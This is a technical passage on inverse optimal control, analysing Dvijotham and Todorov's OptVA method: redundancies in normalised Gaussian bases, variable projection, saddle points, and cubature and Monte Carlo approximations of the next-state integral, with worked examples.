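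The same redundancy means that the data do not determine the centres and widths of the bumps. Take two bumps of height 1 and variance 1, centred at 0 and 2. Adding (0, 0, −½) to both parameter vectors turns them into bumps of variance ½ centred at 0 and 1, the second with a height of 0.37. After normalisation, both pairs give

f₂(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 2x))

and f₁ = 1 − f₂. Dvijotham and Todorov illustrate their fitted bases with ellipses drawn before normalisation. The positions and sizes of these ellipses depend on which of many equivalent settings of θ the optimiser happened to reach, so readers should not make too much of them.

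The differences between parameter vectors do matter, because

log [ fᵢ(x) / fⱼ(x) ] = (θᵢ − θⱼ)·s(x)

Two bases have equal shares where this is zero, which is the border between them. In two dimensions, the border is a straight line if the bases have the same covariance, and usually an ellipse, parabola or hyperbola if they do not. A normalised basis function is therefore easier to picture as a region with soft borders than as a bump.

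The weights have a redundancy of their own. Adding a constant k to all of them gives

Σ (wᵢ + k) fᵢ(x) = v(x) + k

because the bases add up to one. As with a lookup table, the constant has no effect on the policy.

With n state variables, s(x) has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 entries. In two dimensions, s(x) has six entries, so ten bases have 60 shape parameters and 10 weights. The common vector accounts for six of these 70 parameters and the common constant for one, which leaves 63 that can affect the policy. Each basis has 15 shape parameters in four dimensions and 66 in ten. This number grows much more slowly than the size of a table, although a higher-dimensional problem may also need more bases.

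Fixing one θᵢ and one weight at zero removes the redundancies. Nakano's method would need a similar step if its bases were normalised, because its linear system has a unique solution only if the gradients of the bases are linearly independent. Normalised bases add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and are linearly dependent. Nakano's Gaussians are unnormalised and satisfy the independence condition.

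The evidence that adapting the bases helps comes from the metronome task, where a lookup table did poorly with 12,000 transitions. With ten bases in their starting positions, the fitted value function only vaguely resembled the true one, but after OptVA adapted the bases, it was quite accurate. Both fits used ten bases, but the adapted one had 63 effective parameters and the unadapted one had nine. A fairer comparison would be with an eight-by-eight grid of fixed bumps, which has about as many parameters as the adapted fit and keeps the problem convex. Dvijotham and Todorov do not report such a test. The grid might have done well in two dimensions, but in four dimensions 64 bumps give fewer than three along each axis, so the case for moving them is much stronger.

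### Normalised and unnormalised bumps

Dvijotham and Todorov write that normalised Gaussians often work better than unnormalised ones and did so here too, but they give no figures. One likely reason is that an unnormalised sum falls towards zero between widely spaced bumps. With two bumps of standard deviation ½, centred at 0 and 4 and each with a weight of 5, the unnormalised sum halfway between them is 0.003, while the normalised sum is 5. Since low values are good, the unnormalised function has a false valley in the gap. A normalised sum is an average of the weights, so it always lies between the smallest and largest weights.

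Noorizadegan (2026), in *Partition-of-Unity Gaussian Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared normalised and unnormalised Gaussians in ordinary function fitting. The networks are built from adjustable one-variable functions, each a weighted sum of 20 Gaussians with fixed centres. Normalisation reduced the error by 36% to 78% on six continuous target functions, each tested with three sample sizes. It also made the results less sensitive to the choice of width. On a seventh target, which had a jump, normalisation increased the error in five of six settings. Each pass through the training data took 20% to 24% longer with normalisation.

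These results support Dvijotham and Todorov's choice when the value function is smooth, but only indirectly, because the bumps did not move and the data were not an expert's transitions. The result for the seventh target suggests that the choice may work less well in problems with thin walls, where two neighbouring points can have very different values.

Hartmann and Nelles (2009) point out in *On the Smoothness in Local Model Networks* that normalising Gaussians of different widths makes the widest one dominate far from all the centres, because it falls off most slowly. Suppose one Gaussian has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has its centre at 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The narrow one has the larger share of the normalised total from x = 2.67 to x = 8. Beyond 8 the wide one has the larger share again, and at x = 10 its share is 99.6%, so the fitted value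 there is almost entirely the weight meant for the region around 0.

Hartmann and Nelles consider this a problem more for interpreting a model than for its accuracy. In a fitted value function, the risk is greatest outside the data, where nothing corrects the error. Giving all the bases the same covariance prevents the problem. In OptVA the quadratic terms would then cancel, leaving three shape parameters per basis in two dimensions instead of six. But all the borders would be straight, so enclosing a small round valley would take at least four bases, whereas one narrow Gaussian and one broad one can do it if their widths are free.

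### Choosing bases instead of moving them

Another option is to start with a large library of fixed basis functions and keep the useful ones. Only the weights then remain to be fitted, which OptV can do by convex optimisation.

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) selects reward features from a library of candidates. The library contains the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, or 14 candidates for a state with four variables. These are the entries of OptVA's s(x) without the constant, but here they serve directly as features. The method estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each part of the state space. It then scores each trajectory by adding up the log densities of its states, and keeps the features whose totals along a trajectory best predict this score.

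The selected features were tested on three standard control tasks, with results averaged over ten starting points. In CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and the maximum score is 500, the policy from the selected features scored 455. Using all the candidate features gave 115, and using hand-picked features gave 93. On the other two tasks, the selected features scored about as well as the full set of candidates, but the distribution of states their policies visited was considerably closer to the expert's.

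The ranking treats the states in a trajectory as independent, so a feature can score well because gravity often takes the system to certain states, whatever the expert wants. It also tests features one at a time and can miss a pair that is only useful together. The library itself is a more basic limit. The metronome's cost is low at two opposite velocities, and no quadratic function has two separate minima. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest adding higher-order polynomials or radial bumps, but the designer would still have to choose the bumps' positions and widths.

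The diffusion wavelets of Ha and Choi take their shapes from the passive dynamics. Features at level j treat about 2ʲ time steps as one, so level 3 corresponds to about 8 steps and level 8 to about 256. In the simulated building, the features at level 3 roughly matched single rooms, and those at level 8 matched groups of five. Because these features are built from possible movements, they can stop at a wall, whereas a Gaussian depends only on distance and can spread through the wall into the next room.

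These features do not depend on what the expert wants, so Ha and Choi add a selection step. Alongside the smooth features, the construction produces wavelets, which are oscillating functions that hold the detail lost from one level to the next. Ha and Choi score each wavelet by how much it overlaps with the states the expert visited, and add those with the highest scores. This puts the finest detail where the expert spends most time, which is also the idea behind OptVA's starting positions. Their numerical example reports results only for the smooth features, so it does not show how much the selected wavelets help. The construction also starts from a transition matrix over sampled states, which brings back the problem of covering a high-dimensional space.

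### Can a basis set explain the behaviour?

A fitting program returns weights even when no weights could explain the data. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) propose a test for such cases, designed for cost functions. They represent an observed movement as a single point y and assume the person minimised a weighted average of known convex cost functions. Each choice of weights has its own best movement, and the test measures the distance from y to the nearest one.

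For example, suppose the two candidate costs are x² and (x − 1)², with weights 1 − α and α. Their weighted average is lowest at x = α, so the best points fill the interval from 0 to 1. An observation of 0.4 is optimal when α = 0.4, but no choice of α makes an observation of 3 optimal, because it is at least 2 away from every best point.

Checking whether some weights make y exactly optimal is easy. Without constraints on the movement, the weighted gradients of the costs must sum to zero at y. This condition is linear in the weights, so a linear program can check it. The distance is harder to compute because the set of best movements can have a complicated shape. For quadratic costs, Bečanović and colleagues find an upper bound by local search and a lower bound by solving a convex approximation. If the lower bound exceeds the acceptable error, the observer can reject the basis set without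 trying any weights.

They tried the test on 100 noisy points in the plane, with five quadratic costs. The average distance was 4.09, the lower bound was 3.78, and the local search found the correct figure. A common, faster method looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions at y. Its solutions were 6.98 away on average, so a poor result from that method can be due to the method as well as the basis set. The examples had only two or three variables and used no recorded human movements.

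This test does not apply directly to OptVA, which fits values to transitions, but an LMDP allows a simpler one. With unlimited data from an expert who follows the model, the best lookup table reproduces the expert's policy. Any other value function's loss per transition is higher by the average KL divergence between the expert's policy and its own. The extra loss of the best fit with the bases therefore measures what they cannot represent. With limited data the table overfits, so the observer should compare the two fits on transitions that neither used.

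For continuous problems with too many states for a table, Nakano suggests choosing the number and width of the bumps by their score on held-out trajectories. Apart from sampling error, this score is half the squared error in the slope of the value function plus an unknown constant. The observer can use the score to rank basis sets but, because the constant is unknown, cannot tell whether the best one is good enough.

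## Fitting weights and shapes together

OptVA fits adaptable bases by maximising the same likelihood that OptV uses for a lookup table. With v(x) = w·f(x; θ), the loss for a set of recorded transitions is

L(w, θ) = Σ [ w·f(x'ₙ; θ) + log G[exp(−w·f(·; θ))](xₙ) ]

where the sum runs over the transitions. G is again the average over next states under the passive dynamics, now an integral because the states are continuous. For any fixed θ, the bases are ordinary fixed features, so L is convex in w. It is not convex in θ.

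A single shape parameter is enough to show this. Take two bases on a line that meet at a border m,

f₁(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − m))), f₂(x) = 1 − f₁(x)

and fix the weights at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. The value function is then a smooth step, close to 2 on the left of m and close to 0 on the right. If m moves far away in either direction, all the states near the data have the same value, the fitted policy is the passive dynamics, and the loss tends to zero. If the expert prefers states on the right, some position of the border in between makes the loss negative. A convex function that stays bounded along the whole line has to be constant, so this one is not convex.

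### The algorithm

Dvijotham and Todorov exploit the convexity in w by defining a reduced loss, L̃(θ) = min over w of L(w, θ). This is the lowest loss that bases of a given shape can reach. OptVA minimises it in five steps:

1. Choose starting shapes θ.
2. Hold θ fixed and minimise L over the weights by conjugate gradients. Call the result w*(θ).
3. Compute L̃(θ) = L(w*(θ), θ) and its gradient with respect to θ.
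4. Update θ with L-BFGS or conjugate gradients.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer falls appreciably.

Conjugate gradients is a descent method that combines each new gradient with the previous search direction so that successive steps do not undo each other. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss from the last few changes in the gradient, which avoids computing second derivatives.

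Every value of θ that the outer search tries needs its own inner fit. The inner problem is small, with one unknown per basis (ten in the metronome task), and Dvijotham and Todorov report that it converges very quickly. While θ is fixed, a program can also save computation by evaluating the bases once at all the next states it needs and reusing the values throughout the inner fit.

### Why the change in the weights drops out

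When θ changes, the best weights change too, so the gradient of L̃ seems to require the derivative dw*/dθ. The chain rule gives

dL̃/dθ = (dw*/dθ)ᵀ ∂L/∂w + ∂L/∂θ

with both partial derivatives taken at w = w*(θ). But w* minimises L over the weights, without any constraints, so ∂L/∂w is zero there. The first term vanishes whatever dw*/dθ may be, and the gradient of the reduced loss is just ∂L/∂θ with the weights held at w*. Economists know this result as the envelope theorem.

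The argument assumes that w* varies smoothly with θ. Let D be the Hessian of L in the weights and B the matrix of mixed derivatives ∂²L/∂w∂θ. Differentiating the condition ∂L/∂w = 0 gives dw*/dθ = −D⁻¹B if D is invertible. OptVA does not need dw*/dθ, but an outer method that used exact second derivatives would.

### The shape gradient

To find ∂L/∂θ, differentiate the two parts of the loss for one transition. The first part, v(x'ₙ), gives ∂v/∂θ at the state the expert entered. The second part is the logarithm of an average of exp(−v). As in the convexity proof for OptV, its derivative is minus an average under the fitted policy π, this time of ∂v/∂θ. So

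∂L/∂θ = Σ [ ∂v(x'ₙ)/∂θ − Σ π(x'|xₙ) ∂v(x')/∂θ ]

where the outer sum runs over transitions and the inner one over next states. (In a continuous problem the inner sum is an integral, which takes most of the computation.) This has the same form as the gradient for the weights, an observed quantity minus its expected value.

For normalised Gaussians, differentiating the formula for fᵢ gives

∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ = fᵢ(x) [ 1(i = j) − fⱼ(x) ] s(x)

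Multiplying by wᵢ and summing over i leaves

∂v/∂θⱼ = fⱼ(x) [ wⱼ − v(x) ] s(x)

If basis j gets a larger share of the state x, v(x) moves towards wⱼ. The effect is large where the basis already has a substantial share and wⱼ differs from v(x). The derivatives of v(x) with respect to θⱼ sum to zero over all the bases, because adding the same vector to every θⱼ does not change v(x).

In the two-basis example only the border moves, and the derivative becomes

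∂v/∂m = 4 (w₂ − w₁) f₁(x) f₂(x)

With w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 and the border at m = 0, each basis has a share of one half at x = 0, so the derivative of v(0) with respect to m is 4 × 2 × ¼ = 2. Moving the border to 0.1 raises v(0) from 1 to about 1.2.

Now suppose that the passive dynamics lead from some state to x = 0 or x = 2 with equal probability. The values there are 1 and almost 0, so the fitted policy goes to 0 with probability 0.27. The derivative is 2 at x = 0 and 0.003 at x = 2, and its average under the policy is 0.54. A recorded move to 0 therefore contributes 2 − 0.54 = 1.46 to the gradient. The downhill step moves the border left, which lowers v(0) and makes the policy more likely to go to 0. A recorded move to 2 contributes −0.54 and moves the border right. The contributions cancel if 27% of the expert's moves go to 0.

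The figure of 0.003 shows a weakness of the method. Two units from the border, one basis has nearly the whole share, so moving the border has almost no effect. If all the data lie that far away, the gradient is close to zero even when the border is badly placed. The gradient is also zero when the weights are equal, because v is then constant whatever the shapes. A search that starts with all weights at zero and updates everything together therefore cannot change the shapes in its first step. OptVA avoids this by fitting the weights first, unless the best weights are equal.

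### Variable projection

The nested scheme is much older than OptVA. Golub and Pereyra introduced it in 1973 for least-squares problems and called it variable projection. Their method approximates a data vector y by Φ(θ)w, where each column of the matrix Φ(θ) holds one basis function evaluated at the data points. For fixed θ, the best weights are w* = Φ⁺y, where Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ. The fitted vector Φw* is the projection of y onto the space spanned by the columns of Φ, which explains the name. A typical use is in spectroscopy, where the data are a sum of decaying exponentials with unknown amounts and decay rates.

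OptVA is variable projection with a different loss, though Dvijotham and Todorov do not use the term. Unlike least squares, their likelihood has no formula for w*. Shearer and Gilbert (2013), in *A Generalization of Variable Elimination for Separable Inverse Problems Beyond Least Squares*, list the difficulties this can cause. Finding w* may take a lot of computation, constraints on the weights can make w* change abruptly with θ, and fast second-order methods need the derivative of w*. They were considering problems with photon counts and non-negative quantities. These difficulties are smaller for OptVA because its weights are few and unconstrained and its outer search uses only first derivatives.

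*Train Like a (Var)Pro* (Newman, Ruthotto and colleagues, 2020) is more closely related. It extends variable projection to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The last layer of many neural networks is linear, so its weights can correspond to w and the parameters of all the earlier layers to θ. A classifier turns scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the sum. OptVA computes next-state probabilities in the same way, except that it multiplies each exponential by the next state's probability under the passive dynamics and uses one set of weights for all next states.

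Newman and colleagues solve the inner problem with a form of Newton's method and obtain dw*/dθ by differentiating the optimality condition. They tested the method on two regression problems, a segmentation problem and an image classification problem. It converged in fewer steps than methods that trained all the layers together, and in all but one case the resulting networks did better on new data than networks trained with well-tuned stochastic gradient descent. The inner fits added negligible time because evaluating the network took most of the computing time.

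### Inexact inner fits

In practice the inner search stops a little short of w*. If the weights are off by a small vector e, the loss is too high by about ½eᵀDe and the shape gradient is off by about Bᵀe, so the error in the loss shrinks quadratically with e, while the error in the gradient shrinks only linearly.

In the example with next states 0 and 2, suppose 27% of the expert's moves go to 0. For any border position m, some difference between the two weights reproduces this frequency exactly, so the reduced loss does not depend on m and its true slope is zero. If the inner search stops at w₂ = 2.1 instead of 2, the loss per move is too high by only 0.00025, but the computed slope is 0.020. An inner search that stops when the loss settles can therefore stop too early. The size of the remaining inner gradient is a better stopping criterion, though it can also mislead if D is nearly singular.

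Newman and colleagues show the same loss of accuracy numerically. *Variable Projection Methods for Solving Regularized Separable Inverse Problems* (2026) gives stopping rules for the inner search that ensure local convergence for least squares with a penalty on the weights, but they do not cover OptVA's likelihood.

Shearer and Gilbert's method does not require least squares. It computes a search direction from the full gradient, including ∂L/∂w, so it does not assume that the inner fit is exact. It then improves the weights at each trial point before deciding whether to accept that point. This adjustment can only lower the loss, so the usual proof that a line search converges to a stationary point still holds, however rough the adjustment is. The proof requires a loss that is bounded below, a gradient that does not change arbitrarily fast, and well-behaved estimates of the curvature.

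### A small penalty on the weights

D is singular in OptVA because the weights are determined only up to an additive constant. This constant cancels from wⱼ − v(x), so it does not affect the shape gradient. But it leaves w* undetermined and makes the formula for dw*/dθ meaningless.

Newman and colleagues add the penalty (ε/2)‖w‖² to their loss, and the same penalty works here. It adds ε to each diagonal entry of D, which makes the inner problem strictly convex with exactly one solution. At that solution, the weights sum to zero. In the two-basis example, the weights 0 and 2 become −1 and 1, shrunk slightly towards zero. The penalty does not contain θ, so the formula for the shape gradient stays the same. The argument that removes dw*/dθ still holds as long as the inner and outer searches both use the penalised loss.

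The penalty also helps when two bases nearly coincide. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ differ only in the coefficient of x, by 0.01. Then f₁ is approximately ½ + 0.0025x, and a weight difference of 400 gives v(x) ≈ x plus a constant. If the two vectors move closer together, larger weights can produce the same function, but once they coincide, v is constant for any weights and the reduced loss jumps. *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks* (Dus, 2026) proves that such jumps occur in least-squares problems when the bases stop being linearly independent, and smooths them with a penalty on the weights. In one of the paper's regression tests, a penalty of 10⁻¹⁶ was too small to prevent overfitting. The main regression runs used 0.001.

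In a continuous state space, OptVA's loss has no lower bound without the penalty. A basis function can shrink onto a single recorded next state while its weight falls without limit, which makes the likelihood of that transition grow without bound. With the penalty included, the penalty eventually outweighs the gain in likelihood, so the loss is bounded below, as Shearer and Gilbert's theorem requires.

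### Joint and alternating updates

Variable projection is one of three ways to fit two groups of parameters. A joint method updates weights and shapes in the same step. An alternating method improves the weights with the shapes fixed, then the shapes with the weights fixed, and repeats.

Immediately after the weights reach w*, an alternating method computes the same shape gradient as OptVA, but it evaluates every trial θ with the old weights, whereas OptVA refits the weights for each one. Consider the loss ½(w² + 1.9wθ + θ²), which is lowest when both parameters are zero. For a given θ, the best w is −0.95θ, and for a given w, the best θ is −0.95w. Each full round of alternation multiplies θ by 0.9025, so it takes 23 rounds to reduce the error by 90%. Refitting w for each θ gives the reduced loss 0.04875θ², which a single Newton step minimises. OptVA's parameters are linked in a similar way,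 because moving the border and changing w₂ both alter v(0) and can partly compensate for each other.

A single joint Newton step would also solve this quadratic example. Joint methods have more trouble with curved valleys. *A Saddle Point Remedy* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the function (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)². Joint gradient descent needs a step size of about 0.001 to stay stable and takes thousands of steps along the valley floor. For fixed x, the best y is x², which leaves only (1 − x)². Gradient descent on this reduced function can use a step size of 0.4, and its first step takes x from −1.5 to 0.5. The example is unusually favourable because eliminating y removes all the difficulty.

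In *Variable Projection Algorithms*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared the approaches on a less convenient problem. They used least squares to fit a model with three weights and four shape parameters to 200 noisy observations, and repeated this in 100 randomised tests.

| Method | Mean final loss | Spread (±) | Running time relative to variable projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating minimisation | 2.70 | 1.42 | 4.8 |
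| Block coordinate descent (also alternating) | 14.02 | 13.33 | 0.6 |
| Joint Gauss–Newton | 3.20 | 4.69 | 0.5 |
| Variable projection | 2.74 | 5.16 | 1.0 |
| Variable projection with corrected curvature | 2.67 | 0.23 | 0.4 |

Ordinary variable projection did no better on average than alternating minimisation, though it took about a fifth of the time. Its advantage over the joint method is small and could be due to chance, and its large spread means that some runs ended badly. The corrected version was much more consistent. The usual Gauss–Newton method leaves out a part of the curvature that grows with the errors of the fit, and the correction estimates this part from changes in the gradient. OptVA uses L-BFGS, which estimates all of the curvature in that way, so it does not leave this part out. This matters because an expert's moves are partly random, so even a perfect value function would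 leave some error.

### Saddle points

Gan and colleagues also propose an explanation for why variable projection often finds better solutions than joint methods, based on saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. They prove that every local minimum of the reduced loss corresponds to a local minimum of the joint loss, and vice versa. A local maximum of the reduced loss always corresponds to a saddle point of the joint loss. The theorems hold for any smooth loss whose Hessian in the eliminated variables is positive definite, so they apply to OptVA once it has a penalty on the weights.

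Two bases are enough to produce such a point. Suppose the passive dynamics lead to −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the expert goes there 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. With the border at 0, the average share of f₁ is one half under both the passive dynamics and the data, so the best weights are equal, and the loss and all its gradients are zero. In the joint problem this is a saddle point, because the loss falls only if the border and the weights change together in the right combination. In the reduced problem, without the penalty, it is a maximum, and moving the border to 0.5 or −0.5 lowers the loss to about −0.010 per move.

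The same happens for any number of bases. Equal weights always give a loss of zero, so the reduced loss is never positive. When equal weights are best for a set of shapes, the reduced loss is zero, its highest possible value, so downhill steps lead away from those shapes.

At other saddle points, the loss curves downwards in the same number of independent directions in the joint and reduced problems. Eliminating the weights removes only the upward directions that belong to them. Ten bases in two dimensions have 54 shape parameters that affect the fit, so a saddle point becomes a maximum only if the reduced loss curves upwards in none of those directions. Otherwise it remains a saddle point. Poor local minima also remain because, by the theorem, elimination preserves all minima.

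Gan and colleagues found a large practical benefit from variable projection in experiments that all used squared error. In one experiment, they generated 300 data points from a network with five hidden neurons and trained networks of the same size to reproduce them, with 100 random starts for each method. The median squared error of variable projection was around 10⁻²⁰, while many of the runs that optimised all the parameters jointly stopped above 10⁻². In another, they trained a network with eight residual blocks to fit a product of a sine and a cosine, with 16 runs per method. Solving for the last layer at every step gave faster convergence, a lower average error and less variation between runs.

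Gan and colleagues attribute the failed joint runs to saddle points. They rely on theory about large networks, in which points with a high loss are very unlikely to be local minima, but a network with five hidden neurons is not large. Measuring the curvature where the runs stopped would have tested this explanation more directly. Narrow valleys in the loss surface could also explain the results.

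### Convergence theorems for least squares

Several recent theorems give more detail on when variable projection succeeds, but they assume squared error and so do not apply to OptVA's likelihood. Chen and colleagues bound how quickly the error shrinks near a solution. For variable projection, the bound depends only on the current error in the shapes, because the shapes determine the weights. They conclude that variable projection improves most on joint optimisation when there are many weights. OptVA has relatively few, with six shape parameters for every weight in two dimensions.

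*Local Geometry of Least Squares for Unmixing Signals with Parameter-Dependent Dictionaries* (Michelena, Ferreira Da Costa and Picheral, 2026) derives a minimum size for the region around the true parameters in which the loss is strongly convex. Standard gradient methods converge from anywhere inside this region, so the result indicates how close a search has to start. The guaranteed region is larger when the bases respond smoothly to their shape parameters. Variable projection changes the region's guaranteed size because it restricts the search to the surface of optimal weights, where the curvature is more even.

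Michelena and colleagues show that, for peaks with known centres and unknown shapes, the distance between the centres controls both the size of the region and the sensitivity to noise. Heavily overlapping bases probably cause similar trouble in OptVA, since their weights are hard to tell apart under either loss. But OptVA's centres move, so bases that start well separated may end up closer together.

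Dus proves that if the bases are flexible enough, every stationary point of the reduced loss either fits the data exactly or is a global maximum, so there are no poor local minima. This requires at least n − p shape parameters for n data points and p bases. The metronome's 12,000 transitions and ten bases would require at least 11,990, but OptVA had 60. With fewer than n − p, Dus finds that the search can end at a local minimum that does not fit the data.

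## The average over possible next states

OptVA's loss for a recorded transition from xₙ to x'ₙ has two terms. The first, v(x'ₙ), takes one evaluation of the value function. The second is

log G[exp(−v)](xₙ) = log ∫ p(x'|xₙ) exp(−v(x')) dx'

This average makes the probabilities of all possible next states add up to one. It depends on v at every state the passive dynamics could produce, so a program has to recompute it for every starting state in the data whenever a weight or a shape changes. The gradients for the weights and shapes need similar averages.

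The integral over next states is a short sum when v is stored in a lookup table. OptVA instead represents v with normalised Gaussians, which makes v a ratio of sums of exponentials, and the average of exp(−v) then has no closed form.

The integral usually has fewer dimensions than the state. With time step h, the passive dynamics give

x' = x + h a(x) + √h σ B(x) ε

where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each motor. On a pendulum, only the next velocity is random, because the current angle and velocity fix the next angle. The integral is therefore one-dimensional. A robot arm with six motorised joints has twelve state variables but needs only a six-dimensional integral.

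The same property limits what can be learned from the data. Adding any function of the pendulum's angle to v multiplies exp(−v) by the same factor at every possible next state, and the factor cancels from the policy. Under this model, the transitions show how v varies with velocity at each angle, but not how its level differs between angles. Only the limited range of shapes that the bases can take constrains those differences.

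### Grids and cubature

Dvijotham and Todorov put a grid of points around the expected next state and replaced the integral with a sum. This works well in one dimension. For example, if v falls by 1 for each standard deviation of the noise (v = −ε), the exact value of log G is 0.5, and seven grid points spaced one standard deviation apart give 0.496.

A grid with ten points per dimension has a million points in six dimensions. With 12,000 recorded transitions, each trial setting of the basis functions' shapes would require evaluating them at 12 billion points. Dvijotham and Todorov acknowledge that a grid is infeasible in high dimensions and suggest cubature formulas, which approximate an integral by a weighted sum over a few well-chosen points.

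A cubature rule has degree d if it is exact for every polynomial up to degree d but not for every polynomial of degree d + 1. *Exploiting Linear Substructure In LRKFs (Extended)* (2020) explains that Gauss–Hermite product rules use a grid, so p points per dimension become pⁿ points in n dimensions. With four points per dimension, the rule has degree 7 and needs 4,096 points in six dimensions. *Efficient cubature rules* (2017) gives a rule of the same degree that needs 127 points in six dimensions.

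The spherical rule in *Sequential Bayesian experimental design for estimation of extreme-event probability* (2021) has degree 3 and needs two points per dimension, or 12 in six dimensions. For m standard normal variables, the points lie on the axes at a distance √m on either side of the centre, with equal weights. In the example above, if the noise has six dimensions and v depends on one of them, the rule gives 0.591 instead of 0.5. If v falls by only 0.3 per standard deviation, it gives 0.046 instead of 0.045. So 12 points are enough only when the value function changes little over one step.

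A search over basis shapes can also lower the computed loss by placing narrow valleys between the cubature points, where the rule misses them. Suppose the noise is one-dimensional, the two-point rule has points at −1 and 1, and a recorded next state is at 0. A valley in v at 0, with depth 5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, lowers the first term of the loss by 5. With the correct integral, the second term would rise by 2.7, but both cubature points lie outside the valley, so the computed increase is almost zero. Minimising the computed loss therefore favours adding more such valleys. To prevent this, the bases have to stay wide compared with the spacing of the points. Recomputing the final loss with a finer rule would reveal the problem.

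### Random samples and their bias

Monte Carlo integration draws M next states from the passive dynamics and averages exp(−v) over them. Call the average Ĝ. It is an unbiased estimate of G, but its logarithm is too low on average. To see by how much, write Ĝ = G(1 + δ), where δ has mean zero and variance Var(z)/(MG²), with the variance of z taken over the passive dynamics. For small δ,

log Ĝ ≈ log G + δ − δ²/2

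Taking the average removes δ and leaves

average of log Ĝ ≈ log G − Var(z) / (2MG²)

The optimal policy is π(x'|x) = p(x'|x)z(x')/G, so Var(z)/G² is also the variance of π/p under the passive dynamics p. The bias is therefore largest where the fitted policy differs most from the passive dynamics.

For v = −ε, the ratio is e − 1, or about 1.72. Ten samples give a bias of about −0.086 and 100 samples about −0.0086. If the slope is 2 instead of 1, the ratio is 53.6, and even 100 samples are too few for the approximation to be reliable.

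Random errors in log Ĝ tend to cancel over thousands of transitions, but the bias does not. The bias also pushes the fit towards steeper value functions, because the program underestimates the loss more where v varies more. If the true slope is 1 and the program uses 100 samples per transition, the formula predicts a fitted slope of about 1.03. Drawing the samples once and reusing them throughout the search gives a smooth loss that L-BFGS can minimise, but does not remove the bias.

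Computing the gradient requires averages under the fitted policy, and a program can sample from that policy without knowing G. The patent *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* does this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, proposing next states from the passive dynamics. The algorithm always accepts a proposal with a higher desirability than the current sample, and accepts any other with a probability equal to the proposal's desirability divided by the current sample's. In the long run, the accepted states follow the fitted policy. These samples give the gradient but not the loss, which OptVA's line search uses to decide how far to move.

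### The time step

A shorter time step makes the integral easier, because the next states lie closer together and v varies less among them. For h close to zero, the integral reduces to derivatives at a single point. Todorov, in *Eigenfunction approximation methods for linearly-solvable optimal control problems* (2009), gives the expansion for G[z]. In terms of v it becomes

log G[exp(−v)] ≈ −v + h [ ½ ∇vᵀΣ∇v − a·∇v − ½ tr(Σ∇²v) ]

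where Σ = σ²BBᵀ, ∇²v is the matrix of second derivatives and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The right-hand side needs no integral and is quadratic in the weights of fixed bases.

But a short step also makes each transition less informative. The KL divergence between the controlled and passive distributions is proportional to h, so h = 0.01 requires about ten times as many transitions as h = 0.1 to learn the same amount. This probably explains why larger steps worked better for Dvijotham and Todorov. They used h = 0.1 on the pendulum, which gives the passive noise in velocity a standard deviation of 0.32.

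Todorov compared the integral and derivative methods on the forward problem, using 400 fixed Gaussians. The tasks were a pendulum metronome and a car on a hill, both with stops that halt the system suddenly. The integral method produced controllers with average costs of 7.50 on the metronome and 4.64 on the hill, close to the 7.48 and 4.63 from a fine grid of 40,000 states. The derivative method did nearly as well on the hill, at 4.66, but had a higher cost of 7.97 on the metronome. Without noise, its pendulum got stuck at the stops. Todorov attributes this to the collisions, which the optimal controller uses for braking. Collisions can be included in the distribution of next states that the integral averages over, but a derivative at a single point misses them.

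### Gaussian models of desirability

A different choice of unknown function makes the integral exact for steps of any size. Todorov writes the desirability, instead of the value, as a weighted sum of unnormalised Gaussians, z(x) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(x). Since G is linear,

G[z](x) = Σ wᵢ G[fᵢ](x)

and each G[fᵢ] is the integral of a product of two Gaussians, which has a formula. In one dimension, let fᵢ have centre m and variance s², and let the passive dynamics have mean μ and variance τ². Then

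G[fᵢ] = √( s²/(s² + τ²) ) exp( −(μ − m)² / (2(s² + τ²)) )

Averaging makes the bump lower and wider. With s = 0.5 and τ² = 0.1, its height falls from 1 to 0.845 and its standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.59. Todorov also gives the formula for several dimensions, including cases where the noise acts only on the velocities. The method extends to passive dynamics that are mixtures of Gaussians and fixed points, which can be needed to model collisions.

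Todorov used this model to solve forward problems, requiring the unknown weights to satisfy the linear Bellman equation at a chosen set of states. The weights also had to be non-negative because z must be positive. The method also moved and reshaped the Gaussians, and 40 adapted ones did almost as well as 400 fixed ones, with average costs of 7.51 and 4.66. Far from all the Gaussians, −log z is roughly quadratic, so the controller steers the system back towards them.

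In the inverse problem, the loss for one transition becomes

−log Σ wᵢfᵢ(x'ₙ) + log Σ wᵢG[fᵢ](xₙ)

The loss is not convex in the weights wᵢ, as with a lookup table of desirabilities. Fitting log wᵢ instead makes it convex for the table, but not for overlapping Gaussians. With two bases, let s be the second one's share of z(x'ₙ) and S its share of G[z](xₙ). The curvature of the loss with respect to log(w₂/w₁) is S(1 − S) − s(1 − s). In a lookup table, only one basis is active in each state, so s is 0 or 1 and the curvature is never negative. With overlapping Gaussians, s can be 0.5 while S is 0.1, which gives a curvature of −0.16.

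OptVA's inner search would therefore no longer be guaranteed to find the best weights for each setting of the shapes. The formula may still be worth using when noise acts in many directions, because it avoids both cubature error and sampling bias. Todorov's tests did not involve fitting demonstrations, so they do not show how serious the loss of convexity is.

### Estimating a ratio of transition probabilities

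One way to avoid the integral altogether is to treat the cost as a second unknown function. The optimal policy satisfies π(x'|x)/p(x'|x) = z(x')/G[z](x), and the Bellman equation for a first-exit problem gives log G[z](x) = q(x) − v(x). Together they give

log [ π(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ] = v(x) − v(x') − q(x)

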